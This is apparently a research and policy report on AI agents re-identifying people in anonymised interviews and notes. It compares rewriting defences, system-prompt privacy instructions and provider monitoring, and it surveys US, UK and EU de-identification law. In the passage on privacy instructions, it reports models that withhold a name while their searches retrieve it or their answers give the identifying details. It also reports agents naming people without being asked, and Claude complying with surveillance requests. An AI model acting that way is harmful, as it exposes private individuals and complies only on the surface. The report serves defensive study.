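Differentially private rewriting does not require a simulated attacker. DP-BART, for example, converts a text into numbers, limits their size, adds random noise and generates new text from the result.

Frikha and colleagues tested DP-BART with ε at 1,000 and 2,500. At 1,000, the factor *e*^ε that is supposed to limit the original text's influence on the result has 435 digits, so it sets no meaningful limit. The noise still ruined the text, which scored 39 out of 100 for usefulness, and the attacker still inferred 28 per cent of attributes. At 2,500, the text barely changed, and the attacker inferred about as many attributes as from the original.

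### Tests against agents that search the web

None of the methods described so far was tested against an agent with web search. Adversarial anonymisation also targets only eight attributes, which leave out many of the details an agent would search for, such as the lifeboat.

Li and colleagues designed AURA to defend against this kind of attacker. Running a web-search agent in every round of rewriting would be expensive, so AURA runs one once, on the original transcript, to find which kinds of detail lead to the speaker. It adds these, such as research area or career stage, to the usual eight attributes. The adversarial loop then rewrites the transcript, and AURA compares the result with the original to locate the identifying passages.

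The next stage restores some of the lost content. A model writes four sets of replacements for the identifying passages and leaves the rest of the original transcript alone. AURA rejects any set that is still too specific, then picks the one that leaks least. If sets tie, it picks the one that loses the least research content.

Li and colleagues tested AURA and other methods on their 53 re-identifiable Anthropic interviews. To measure how useful the edited transcripts remained, they paired facts about each speaker, such as their field, with facts about how that speaker used AI. A pair counted as kept only if another model could recover both facts from the edited transcript.

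| Method | Re-identified by GPT-5.1 | Re-identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Re-identified by Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs of facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity masking | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes only (GPT-4.1) | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
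| AURA with added attributes (Qwen3.5-35B) | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| Word-by-word noise, ε = 100 | 11 | 13 | 3 | 55.2% |
| Word-by-word noise, ε = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

Simply asking a model to anonymise an interview gives limited protection. The detailed instructions, which listed what to preserve as well as what to remove, left about twice as many speakers identifiable as the short instructions did. With the usual eight attributes, AURA protected speakers about as well as adversarial anonymisation and kept more content. Its extra protection came from adding to those attributes the details that the web-search agent had used.

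AURA with added attributes comes closest to being both private and useful, but it still left between two and seven of the 53 speakers identifiable, depending on the attacker. One identifiable speaker is enough to fail the EDPB's test. The sample is small, so the true rates could be considerably higher.

Wen and Li tested simpler edits against 12 attackers on 143 of their synthetic AgentDoxx interviews. They chose only interviews in which at least one attacker had already identified the speaker. The starting accuracy of 75.1 per cent is therefore much higher than it was across all 822 interviews, and the results show how well the edits protect people known to be at risk.

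| Edit | Characters changed | Mean accuracy of 12 attackers | Accuracy of the best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Entity masking | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Paraphrase of identifying passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Masking and paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Redaction of identifying passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

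After masking, at least one attacking model still succeeded on 85.3 per cent of the interviews, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached that rate by itself. This rate matters more to a publisher than the mean, which includes weak models that a determined attacker would not choose.

Wen and Li used records of earlier attacks, including the attackers' search queries, to find the identifying passages. One model marked the passages that had revealed people's identities, and Wen and Li trained a small open model to mark similar ones in new interviews. The small model found 52 per cent of what the first model would have marked. Deleting the passages it chose protected people much better than masking names. Deletion also protected people better than paraphrasing the same passages, because a paraphrase keeps the facts.

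False details reduced mean accuracy slightly more than redaction, while changing about a third as much text. They stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. In others, the editing had changed one mention of a fact but missed a second. Several models also flagged the false details as inconsistent with the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. The researchers created the false details using a list of true facts about each speaker, so a publisher using this method would have to compile such a list for every interviewee.

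### What the edits cost

Researchers often need the same details that identify people. Li and colleagues found that the best version of AURA preserved 97.5 per cent of the facts about how people used AI, but only 75 per cent of the facts about the speakers. Researchers could still use the edited transcripts to study how professionals use AI, but they would have trouble comparing nurses with teachers because the edits often generalised occupations.

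Rewriting can also introduce false facts, which are harder to notice than missing ones because they leave no visible gap. Human readers found false information in 13 per cent of the passages rewritten by AURA, 19 per cent of those from adversarial anonymisation and 50 per cent of those from a single rewrite with short instructions. The last two figures are rough because each is based on only 16 passages.

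In one error, AURA described a speaker who was close to finishing a doctorate as someone who had recently finished a research project. In another interview, it changed a supervisor's suggestion during a graduate course into a colleague's suggestion during a larger research effort. The edited transcripts still described correctly what these people did with AI, but a study comparing students with established researchers could put both speakers in the wrong group. Enough such errors could create a false difference between the groups or hide a real one.

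IncogniText deliberately inserts false information. When Duan and colleagues ran it on Llama 3 8B, an automated judge found invented content in about 65 per cent of the rewritten synthetic conversations. Frikha and colleagues argue that the writer wants these changes. That is a good argument for someone disguising their own forum posts, but not for a hospital or a research archive, whose readers expect the facts to be true. A publisher could warn readers which kinds of detail are false, but an attacker could use the same warning to disregard those details.

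False details can also lead an agent to the wrong person, such as a real dental nurse in Bristol. Wen and Li therefore recommend counting wrong identifications as well as correct ones when testing a defence.

Masking lets readers of medical and legal documents see what is missing and trust the rest. Staab and colleagues accept that masking may suit such documents better than rewriting, since readability matters less there.

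### Later attackers and released text

A rewriting loop stops when its attacking model can infer nothing more from the text. Any clue that this model misses stays in the text, where a stronger model may detect it. A real attacker may also have information that the attacking model lacked. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee in either case.

The choice of attacking model mattered most for entity masking, where GPT-5.4-mini identified 14 more speakers than GPT-5.1. When Li and colleagues repeated attacks with the same models two or three months later, the results differed only slightly more than between two runs on the same day. Over a few months, a new model is therefore a greater threat than changes to the web, although a new publication can still expose a particular person.

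Better models are also more effective at anonymising text. In Staab and colleagues' tests, larger models in the same family removed more clues while preserving more of the text. But, as Ohm pointed out, better methods cannot protect information that is already public.

If Anthropic withdrew its interview transcripts, anyone who downloaded them in December 2025 could still search them with newer models. Replacing a released dataset with a more carefully edited version may even help an attacker who kept the first one, because comparing the two would show which passages the publisher considers identifying.

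## Model safeguards and limits on access to data

Editing a text does not protect copies that are already public, but the companies that provide language models can make those copies harder to exploit. They can train a model to refuse re-identification requests, give it standing instructions, monitor how customers use it, or check what an agent retrieves. A publisher that has not yet released its data can decide who gets access and in what form.

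### What providers' policies prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

This ban depends on the user's purpose. A consultant who identified a commenter out of curiosity would not obviously break it, although other clauses forbid violating privacy law or collecting private information without permission. Journalism and authorised security research are allowed unless they serve a prohibited purpose.

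OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid compromising other people's privacy, for example by aggregating or profiling their private information without authorisation. They also forbid classifying people by inferring sensitive attributes. They have no clause specifically about identifying the writer of an anonymous text. The ban on compromising privacy probably covers this, but a user could argue that a name found on a public web page is not private information.

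*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. The restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were, and created particular difficulties for security researchers, social scientists and psychologists. For example, OpenAI's current policy bans "unsolicited safety testing", so someone who wants to measure how well its models re-identify people may need its permission.

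A usage policy is part of a contract, so under the EDPB's draft guidelines a recipient can't show that its data are anonymous just by citing chatbot terms that forbid identifying people. The protection these terms offer depends on how well the provider enforces them.

### Refusals and privacy instructions

Published attacks provide little evidence of how much protection refusals give. When Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists Anthropic had interviewed, 22 attempts produced no name. The paper does not separate refusals, which may have protected people the agent could have found, from cases where the agent abstained, perhaps only because it found nobody.

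A model can refuse a request to identify someone only if it recognises that the request would do so. Li points out that a model cannot verify a user's intent, and a request to find the paper that matches a description is routine in any library. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking their own method because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which are common uses of models. The agents that linked records while answering a business question had not been asked to identify anyone. A model that refused all such work would be of little use for literature searches, fact-checking or a publisher's own privacy tests.

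A system instruction is text that the organisation deploying a model adds to every conversation. Wen and Li tested an instruction not to identify anyone or do anything that could help to identify them. They still asked the models to identify the interviewees in the same 143 synthetic interviews they had used to test edited text. Mean accuracy across 12 model configurations fell from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent, lower than with any of the edits. The table shows eight of the configurations.

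| Model | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with the instruction | Interviews where searches still retrieved the person's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning effort | 95.1% | 0.0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0.0% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2% | 2.1% | 26% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 86.0% | 13.3% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
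| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 61.5% | 58.0% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |

Llama 4 Maverick was slightly more accurate with the instruction than without it, and named somebody in 139 of the 143 interviews. More reasoning made models more likely to comply. Under the instruction, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 58.0 per cent with minimal reasoning to 11.2 per cent with high reasoning, even though more reasoning made it better at identifying people when the instruction was absent.

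Such an instruction suits a consultancy that wants to keep its staff from learning names by accident. It offers no protection against someone who runs the model themselves and chooses its instructions.

### Names retrieved but not stated

The 12 configurations produced 1,716 answers under the privacy instruction, of which 727 named someone, rightly or wrongly, and 989 named no one. In 37 per cent of the 989, the model's searches had already retrieved the right person's name, and 58 per cent of the 989 still gave distinguishing details about the person. One model withheld the name of a research fellow in biochemical engineering but gave the fellow's two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship, which together would make a good search query. Another model searched twice for the person's real name, retrieved eight pages that contained it, and returned an empty answer.

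Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest effort both get a perfect score when only the final answers are scored. But Gemini's searches retrieved the name more than three times as often as Terra's, and nearly all its answers that withheld a name described the identifying evidence, while Terra usually returned nothing. This difference also matters for the legal test, because a consultancy will struggle to argue that it has no realistic means of identifying people who wrote anonymous comments if it keeps its agent's search logs and they contain those people's names.

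In the tests without the instruction, when the name appeared in the search results, an identification usually followed. The instruction reduced the share of attempts that retrieved the name from 76.6 to 43.8 per cent, so it affected the searches as well as the answers.

Wen and Li want evaluators to audit an agent's searches as well as its answers. A provider could also check the searches while the agent is working and stop it when its queries start to narrow to one private individual. That would interrupt some legitimate work, such as an editor checking a source, and would miss names that a model recalls from training. Wen and Li estimate that a defence aimed only at retrieved evidence would still allow about half of the correct identifications by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

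### Monitoring how customers use a model

A provider that monitors accounts can notice a pattern across many requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and some of the surveillance cases resemble attacks that researchers have tested. One account, which Anthropic links to a commercial surveillance vendor, gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts. Claude returned each poster's likely location, demographic group and political leaning, with confidence ratings. In another case, an operation aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to connect people's identities across platforms while tracking Uyghurs in Syria. These cases show attribute inference and linkage in use outside research, although neither involved an anonymised dataset.

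Anthropic banned the first account while the project was still a pilot, and found no evidence that the vendor had reached later stages, such as infiltrating private groups. It was slower to act in other cases, including a Chinese surveillance case in which Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic writes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

A ban also has no effect on software that runs outside the provider's systems. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so it kept running after a ban on the consultant's account ended the design work. Developers of open-weight models can train them to refuse requests, but they can't monitor what people do with downloaded copies, and later users can change the training.

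It is hard to tell how often monitoring stops re-identification. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that figure covers every kind of violation. Monitoring itself intrudes on privacy, because the provider has to process whatever customers submit, including confidential interviews that a publisher is only testing.

### Limits on collecting and sharing data

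Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can request user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. They did not test these measures. The measures would mainly hinder attacks that compare a profile with a whole pool of candidates. At an illustrative limit of 100 accounts an hour, collecting the roughly 89,000 Hacker News accounts in their experiment would take 37 days. The limit would do little to protect someone an attacker was already looking for, since the agents in Wen and Li's tests made at most ten searches per interview.

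If platforms closed bulk access to everyone, much of the harm would fall on researchers. Studies of online communities often need data from thousands of accounts, as Lermen and colleagues' experiments did. Outsiders would also find it harder to discover how exposed users are to re-identification.

A publisher can instead give different people different levels of access. It might publish summary tables for everyone, offer edited transcripts to registered researchers, and let a few vetted teams read the originals. Vetting keeps out strangers and makes each reader accountable, but an approved reader can still recognise someone or give the text to an AI agent. Vetting also favours researchers the publisher already knows.

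Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and processed datasets. This avoids giving others a working attack, but it makes the results harder to reproduce.

### Research without taking the text away

In a secure environment, researchers analyse data on the holder's computers and take away only approved results. Researchers who can read the text can study its wording and check their interpretations, but they may recognise a speaker. A stricter design lets them ask questions about the data without reading it.

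*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic tried the stricter design that year. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The system then grouped similar answers and dropped groups with too few users or conversations. Staff reviewed descriptions of the remaining groups, then shared them with the researchers along with the number of conversations in each group.

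The researchers therefore had no transcript to give to an agent. A reader can still infer a small count by subtraction, even if the system has suppressed that category. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

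The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but it contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does. Some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected the wording had distorted them.

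Independence is harder to guarantee when a company controls the data. Anthropic chose partners it already had relationships with, and it redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups in each study. The partners could publish unfavourable findings, and Anthropic released the same outputs publicly. Other researchers can reanalyse those outputs but can't check them against the conversations.

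This was much more cautious than the company's handling of its interviews in December 2025, when it published the transcripts themselves and relied on participants' consent. According to Li, Anthropic called that release a one-time effort, but it was already planning more interviews and said it might include anonymised responses in published findings. Wen and Li note that publishers of other large chat collections, including WildChat, have usually relied on masking explicit identifiers.

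### Testing with a model as the attacker

Before releasing the results of the pilot, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. The test assumed an attacker with access to anything on the open web and to the most capable models. Narrowing a result down to a few people could also count as a success, depending on the subject. For example, narrowing it down to twenty people would matter more for a group of conversations about ending a relationship than for one about swimming.

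The team identified no users, but it linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group and to run the same kind of linking test on future releases. The result is good evidence that these grouped descriptions are hard to trace to individual users, but an interview gives an agent far more details to search for.

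Testing whether interviewees can be re-identified costs little compared with conducting the interviews. At the prices researchers have paid for their attacks, one attempt on each of Anthropic's 1,250 transcripts would have cost at most $5,000. Lermen and colleagues recommend such tests before any public release. The tests could limit open research, because a publisher may have to withhold the most detailed interviews, which are often the most useful.

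Publishers who test their data against today's models cannot rely on the results for later ones. Wen and Li used 143 interviews to test defences. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42 per cent of them with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95 per cent at its highest reasoning effort. Wen and Li therefore want developers to measure re-identification in their safety tests before releasing a model. The results would help publishers decide when to test their own data again. Testing before release also gives the developer of an open-weight model a last chance to add safeguards before people can download it.

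## De-identification tests in the United States and the United Kingdom

The US and UK also relax their rules for data that no longer identify anyone, but some of their tests don't depend on what a recipient could do with an AI agent. The US health privacy rule lets a hospital either remove a fixed list of identifiers or ask an expert to assess whether the recipient could identify anyone. California requires promises from everyone who holds the data, and a US national security rule applies whether or not the data identify anyone. The UK applies much the same test as the EU and also makes re-identification a crime.

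### Removing 18 identifiers

The US rule comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors. Once they have de-identified a record, the rule no longer limits what they do with it. The current text is in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

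Under the simpler method, called Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, record numbers and full-face photographs. The hospital must remove every place smaller than a state, but it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if they cover more than 20,000 people. It may keep the year of a date but not the day or month, and it must group all ages over 89 together. The last of the 18 kinds is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

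The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) interprets this as clear and direct knowledge. In one of its examples of such knowledge, a patient gives birth to an unusually large number of children and the hospital knows that the media covered the birth.

The list works well for tables. HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code are unique for about 0.04 per cent of US residents, whereas full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes single out most people. It works less well for prose, where a hospital has to remove only what it can recognise as an identifier. In an HHS example, a patient's intake notes contain the words "Newark, NJ" with no explanation. The hospital may leave them in because they could refer to the patient's home, a previous doctor or a car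 accident, although an agent could search for all three.

### A note that passes the list

Suppose a hospital has removed the patient's name, record number, town and school from this invented note, along with the day and month of the visit:

> Minnesota, 2025. A 52-year-old woman broke her left wrist in a fall while curling and will miss the rest of the league season. She teaches high-school chemistry and keeps bees. She has been drinking heavily since her divorce and has not told her employer.

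Nothing in the note belongs to the first 17 categories. A strict regulator might call the combination of facts a unique characteristic. But HHS's example of such a characteristic is a job that only one person holds, president of the state university, whereas many women in Minnesota curl and many teach chemistry.

An agent could compare the team lists on curling clubs' websites with the staff pages of nearby schools. If one woman's name appeared on both, a club newsletter wishing her a quick recovery would confirm the match. The recipient would then know about her drinking, which was on none of those pages.

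Safe Harbor still protects the hospital as long as it doesn't know this could happen. HHS says that a hospital can know of published re-identification studies without having "actual knowledge" in the legal sense, because it need not "presume such capacities of all potential recipients". That was reasonable when few people had the skills to re-identify patients, but it is much less so now that agents are sold to the public. HHS last reviewed the guidance in February 2025, and it does not mention AI.

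In one of HHS's examples, a hospital has actual knowledge if someone tells it that the recipient has "a readily available mechanism" for determining a patient's identity. It is unclear whether an ordinary subscription to an AI agent counts as such a mechanism.

Safe Harbor also discourages testing. The hospital can lawfully share the note if it never runs an agent on it, but if it runs one and gets the right name, it has actual knowledge and can no longer share the note as it stands.

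### What an expert has to assume

The other method requires someone with statistical and scientific experience to determine that the risk of identification is "very small", and to document the analysis. The expert considers whether an "anticipated recipient" could identify a patient from the information alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no numerical limit for this risk and does not require the expert to hold a particular qualification.

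According to HHS, a record can be linked to a person only if the record is distinctive, another source gives a name alongside the same facts, and there is a way to connect the two. The facts in the curling note are distinctive together, the club and school websites supply names, and an agent can now connect the note to a name for a few dollars.

An expert should therefore assume that the recipient has a capable model with web search, unless the recipient must work in a secure environment that controls both. The expert should also consider clues that seem medically irrelevant, since the hobby reveals much more than the wrist fracture.

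The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) treats the price of outside information as a factor in re-identification risk. It notes in its guidance that voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same health data could be riskier to share in North Carolina. Other sources that could help identify people, such as staff pages and club newsletters, are free everywhere.

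This method's weakness is that it covers only anticipated recipients. HIPAA does not stop a recipient from passing de-identified notes to someone better able to re-identify patients, although the expert can require a contract forbidding this as a condition of sharing. If a hospital or its contractor re-identifies a patient, HIPAA protects the information again, but it usually would not apply to a data broker that did the same.

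HIPAA also allows an intermediate form, the limited data set, which suits detailed notes better. It may include towns, full dates and ZIP codes, but it remains protected health information. A hospital may share it only for research, public health or healthcare operations, and the recipient must agree in writing not to identify or contact the patients.

### California's promises

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers businesses that hold personal information about the state's residents. Information is "deidentified" if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep the information from being associated with a consumer or household, publicly commit to not re-identifying it, and bind recipients by contract to the same restrictions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2022).

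This definition took effect in 2023. The state's detailed rules, CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), leave it unchanged.

A business can't call its data deidentified without making a public commitment, even if nobody could identify the people in them. Even if it makes all the promises, the data don't qualify if someone could reasonably link them to a person, as with the curling note. European regulators treat contracts as an optional supplement to technical measures, whereas California makes them compulsory. California's requirement makes open publication difficult, because a business can hardly bind everyone who downloads a file to a contract.

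California has stricter rules for patient information de-identified under HIPAA. Section 1798.148 prohibits any "business or other person" from re-identifying it or attempting to (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023). Someone who asks an agent to name a patient could therefore break the law even if the agent finds nobody. Exceptions include treatment and tests that the data holder has commissioned.

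According to Goodwin (2022), contracts to sell or license such data must mention the ban and forbid the buyer from passing the data to anyone who has not accepted contractual restrictions. This fills part of the gap in the federal rule, because each new recipient must also accept restrictions.

### A rule that ignores identifiability

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) is a national security rule. It prohibits or restricts transactions that would give certain countries, or people and companies connected to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* explains that the rule took effect on 8 April 2025 and that the countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

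The US rule on access to sensitive personal data defines bulk data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted", according to the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025). eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* still included this definition in July 2026. In the 2024 executive order behind the rule, President Biden warned that better technology increasingly allows countries of concern to re-identify such data.

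Whether the regulations apply depends on the kind of data, the recipient and the number of people. ReadRegs, an online copy of the regulations, gives thresholds of more than 10,000 US persons for financial or health data and more than 100,000 for certain personal identifiers.

A hospital that wanted to send 20,000 de-identified notes to a contractor in China would have to follow this rule even if an expert had found the risk of identification very small. Nobody has to reassess the data when a better model comes out. But the rule can restrict harmless data, and it would not stop the hospital from sending 5,000 notes as revealing as the curling note. It also does not cover recipients in most countries.

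### The motivated intruder

When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR's test, under which data is personal if someone can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considers data anonymous when the chance of identification is "sufficiently remote". In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the ICO accepts that whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it, with the same exception as in the EU for companies that process data on someone else's behalf.

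The ICO recommends judging the chance of identification by imagining a motivated intruder who wants to identify someone in the data. DWF (2021) describes the intruder in the 2021 draft of the guidance as reasonably competent, with access to appropriate resources and no prior knowledge. Boyes Turner, another law firm, adds that the resources include the internet and that the intruder can question people who know about the person. An intruder with the curling note could therefore phone the clubs.

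The test assumes that someone is trying to re-identify people in the data, so it avoids a difficulty with HIPAA's expert method and with arguments that a consultant has no interest in doing so. It also assumes that they have the skills of an ordinary capable person, and AI agents have increased what such a person can do.

The ICO's list of factors includes cost, time and the state of technology but doesn't name AI tools. However, the ICO says organisations should give more weight to a method as it becomes more feasible and cost-effective. On that principle, organisations in 2026 should assume that a competent intruder has an AI agent.

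The assumption of no prior knowledge is harder to apply, because an intruder who knows nothing about the people in a dataset can still use a model that reproduces information about some of them from its training data. The AgentDoxx experiments in effect ran the motivated intruder test with a language model as the intruder, with and without web search.

The ICO discussed agents in a report on 8 January 2026, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). The ICO writes that agents make AI systems better able to work with contextual information. Wiggin quotes the ICO's concern about agents "rapidly inferring and creating new personal information at scale". But the report is not formal guidance, as Slaughter and May point out, so the ICO is not telling organisations to include agents in their tests.

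### The UK offence of re-identification

Section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller who de-identified them. Data count as de-identified if nobody could attribute them to a specific person "without more". The curling note would count as de-identified, because someone would have to run a search to name the patient. It is also an offence to knowingly or recklessly process data that someone has unlawfully re-identified. The penalty for either offence is a fine.

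A consultant who asks an agent to name the patient would probably commit the offence. Liability is less clear if the consultant asks an ordinary business question and the agent's answer includes a name. The consultant did not intend to identify anyone, so a prosecutor would have to show recklessness, perhaps by proving that the consultant knew agents sometimes name people without being asked.

The Act provides defences for preventing crime, for acting in the public interest and for some journalism and academic work. Section 172 adds a defence for people who test whether de-identification works. They must reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest, must not intend to cause damage or distress, and must tell the controller or the Commissioner about the re-identification within 72 hours where feasible. Li, who reported the attack on Anthropic's interviews a day after their release,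 would have met that deadline. The UK defence does not require advance permission, so it protects independent researchers more broadly than California's exception for commissioned tests.

The ICO lets organisations take legal prohibitions into account when they assess the chance of identification. But the offence of re-identification can't make data anonymous by itself. If it could, every dataset without names would be anonymous, and the offence, which covers only personal data, would never apply.

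The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not change this offence in substance or redefine personal data. An earlier bill, which lapsed before the 2024 election, would have narrowed the definition of an identifiable person. But the ICO is reviewing its anonymisation guidance because of the 2025 Act, so the wording of the motivated intruder test may change.

### How the tests compare

| Test | Whose ability to identify people counts | Whether the answer can expire | Free text |
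|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, list of identifiers | Nobody's, unless the hospital has actual knowledge | No expiry date | Remove recognisable identifiers; other clues can stay |
| HIPAA, expert | The anticipated recipient's | The expert may set a time limit | Assess any clue the recipient could use |
| California | Not specified; the link must be reasonably possible | No expiry date, but the duties continue | No separate rule |
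| Justice Department | Nobody's | No | Covers data "in any format" |
| UK | The holder's and that of anyone reasonably likely to gain access | Yes | No separate rule; any clue can count |

The answers on expiry differ more than the table suggests. When an expert's time limit runs out, HHS does not treat data a hospital has already shared as insufficiently protected. The expert only has to reassess future releases. If a hospital sends notes to a researcher every month and a much better model comes out in November, the December notes may need heavier editing, but the researcher can keep the earlier ones.

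In the UK, organisations that treat data as anonymous must keep that decision under review as technology changes. According to Taylor Wessing, the ICO also expects them to monitor newly public datasets. If a UK researcher held the same notes, all of them could become personal data, including those received years before.

HHS's approach gives researchers certainty but leaves patients at greater risk if their notes are already in circulation. The UK's approach is meant to protect those patients, but it works only if the researcher notices that a new model can identify them.

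## Proposals to keep, narrow or replace the European test

EU law has the same weakness as UK law, because a recipient may not notice when a new model makes its anonymous data personal. EU legislators are now deciding whether to rewrite the test, but they started this work to cut compliance costs, not because of language models.

### The Commission's proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would add an entity-by-entity test to Article 4(1). According to ICLE, a think tank that favours the change, information would not be personal data for an entity that cannot identify the person by the means it is reasonably likely to use. A new Article 41a would let the Commission use implementing acts, which are binding rules that don't need a new law, to set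 technical criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain entities.

That much is close to the SRB judgment, but the proposal goes further on later recipients. In the wording Mondaq quotes, information "does not become personal for that entity merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify someone. Under an accompanying recital, reproduced in national governments' comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), passing the information to someone with the means to identify people makes it personal "only for" that recipient.

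The Court reasoned differently. A consultant might hold coded comments that it cannot attribute to anyone, and sell them to a data broker that can attribute them. The table compares the Court's reasoning with the Commission's proposal and the text that national governments agreed in October 2026.

| | While the consultant keeps the comments | When it sells them | Once the broker has them |
|---|---|---|---|
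| Court, SRB judgment | Not personal | Personal for the purposes of the sale | Personal |
| Commission proposal | Not personal | Not personal for the consultant | Personal |
| Governments' text | Not personal | The sale is processing of personal data | Personal |

The consultant needs a legal basis for the sale under the Court's reasoning, but would not need one under the Commission's proposal. The commenters would then have to assert their rights against a broker they had never heard of. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, reads the clause as an attempt to avoid a "knock-on" effect, in which data become personal for a sender because of what the recipient can do.

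Agents limit how much the clause would help the consultant, because comments with clues that an agent can search for are personal data for both companies. The clause matters most when the broker has information that the consultant lacks, such as a list of the bank's shareholders.

### How the governments rewrote it

In Joint Opinion 2/2026, adopted on 10 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) welcomed much of the package but urged legislators to reject the new definition. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB and EDPS on EU Digital Omnibus*, they wrote that the changes "clearly go beyond" the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also thought that the Commission should not decide by implementing act what is no longer personal data, since that decision determines what the law covers. IAPP, the association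 of privacy professionals, reports their further objection that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

The Council, which represents national governments, produced its first draft ten days later. The draft dropped both the new definition and the Commission's power to set criteria. Business federations from 11 countries protested in a joint statement, B9+ (2026), that this undermined one of the package's main simplifications. Governments disagreed about the deletion. Austria welcomed it, while Sweden wanted to keep working on a clearer definition. France, in comments circulated by the Council of the EU (2026), supported keeping the current definition as interpreted in the Court's most recent case law, including the SRB judgment. Poland was open to a solution that left the definition unchanged.

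Later drafts took roughly that course by moving the subject into a separate article on pseudonymisation. A June version from the Council of the EU (2026) added a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to others. Cyprus, then chairing the Council, could not secure agreement on the text. Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ireland took over the chair in July and reopened the question. Its compromise of 3 September stated that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, as Tar reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026).

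The governments agreed their negotiating position, document ST-14756-2026-INIT, on 21 October 2026. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), it keeps the definition of personal data word for word but adds Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party who cannot identify the person. If that party passes the data to someone who can identify the person, it is processing personal data again. Anyone who processes data on another's behalf always remains under the GDPR. The EDPB is to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice.

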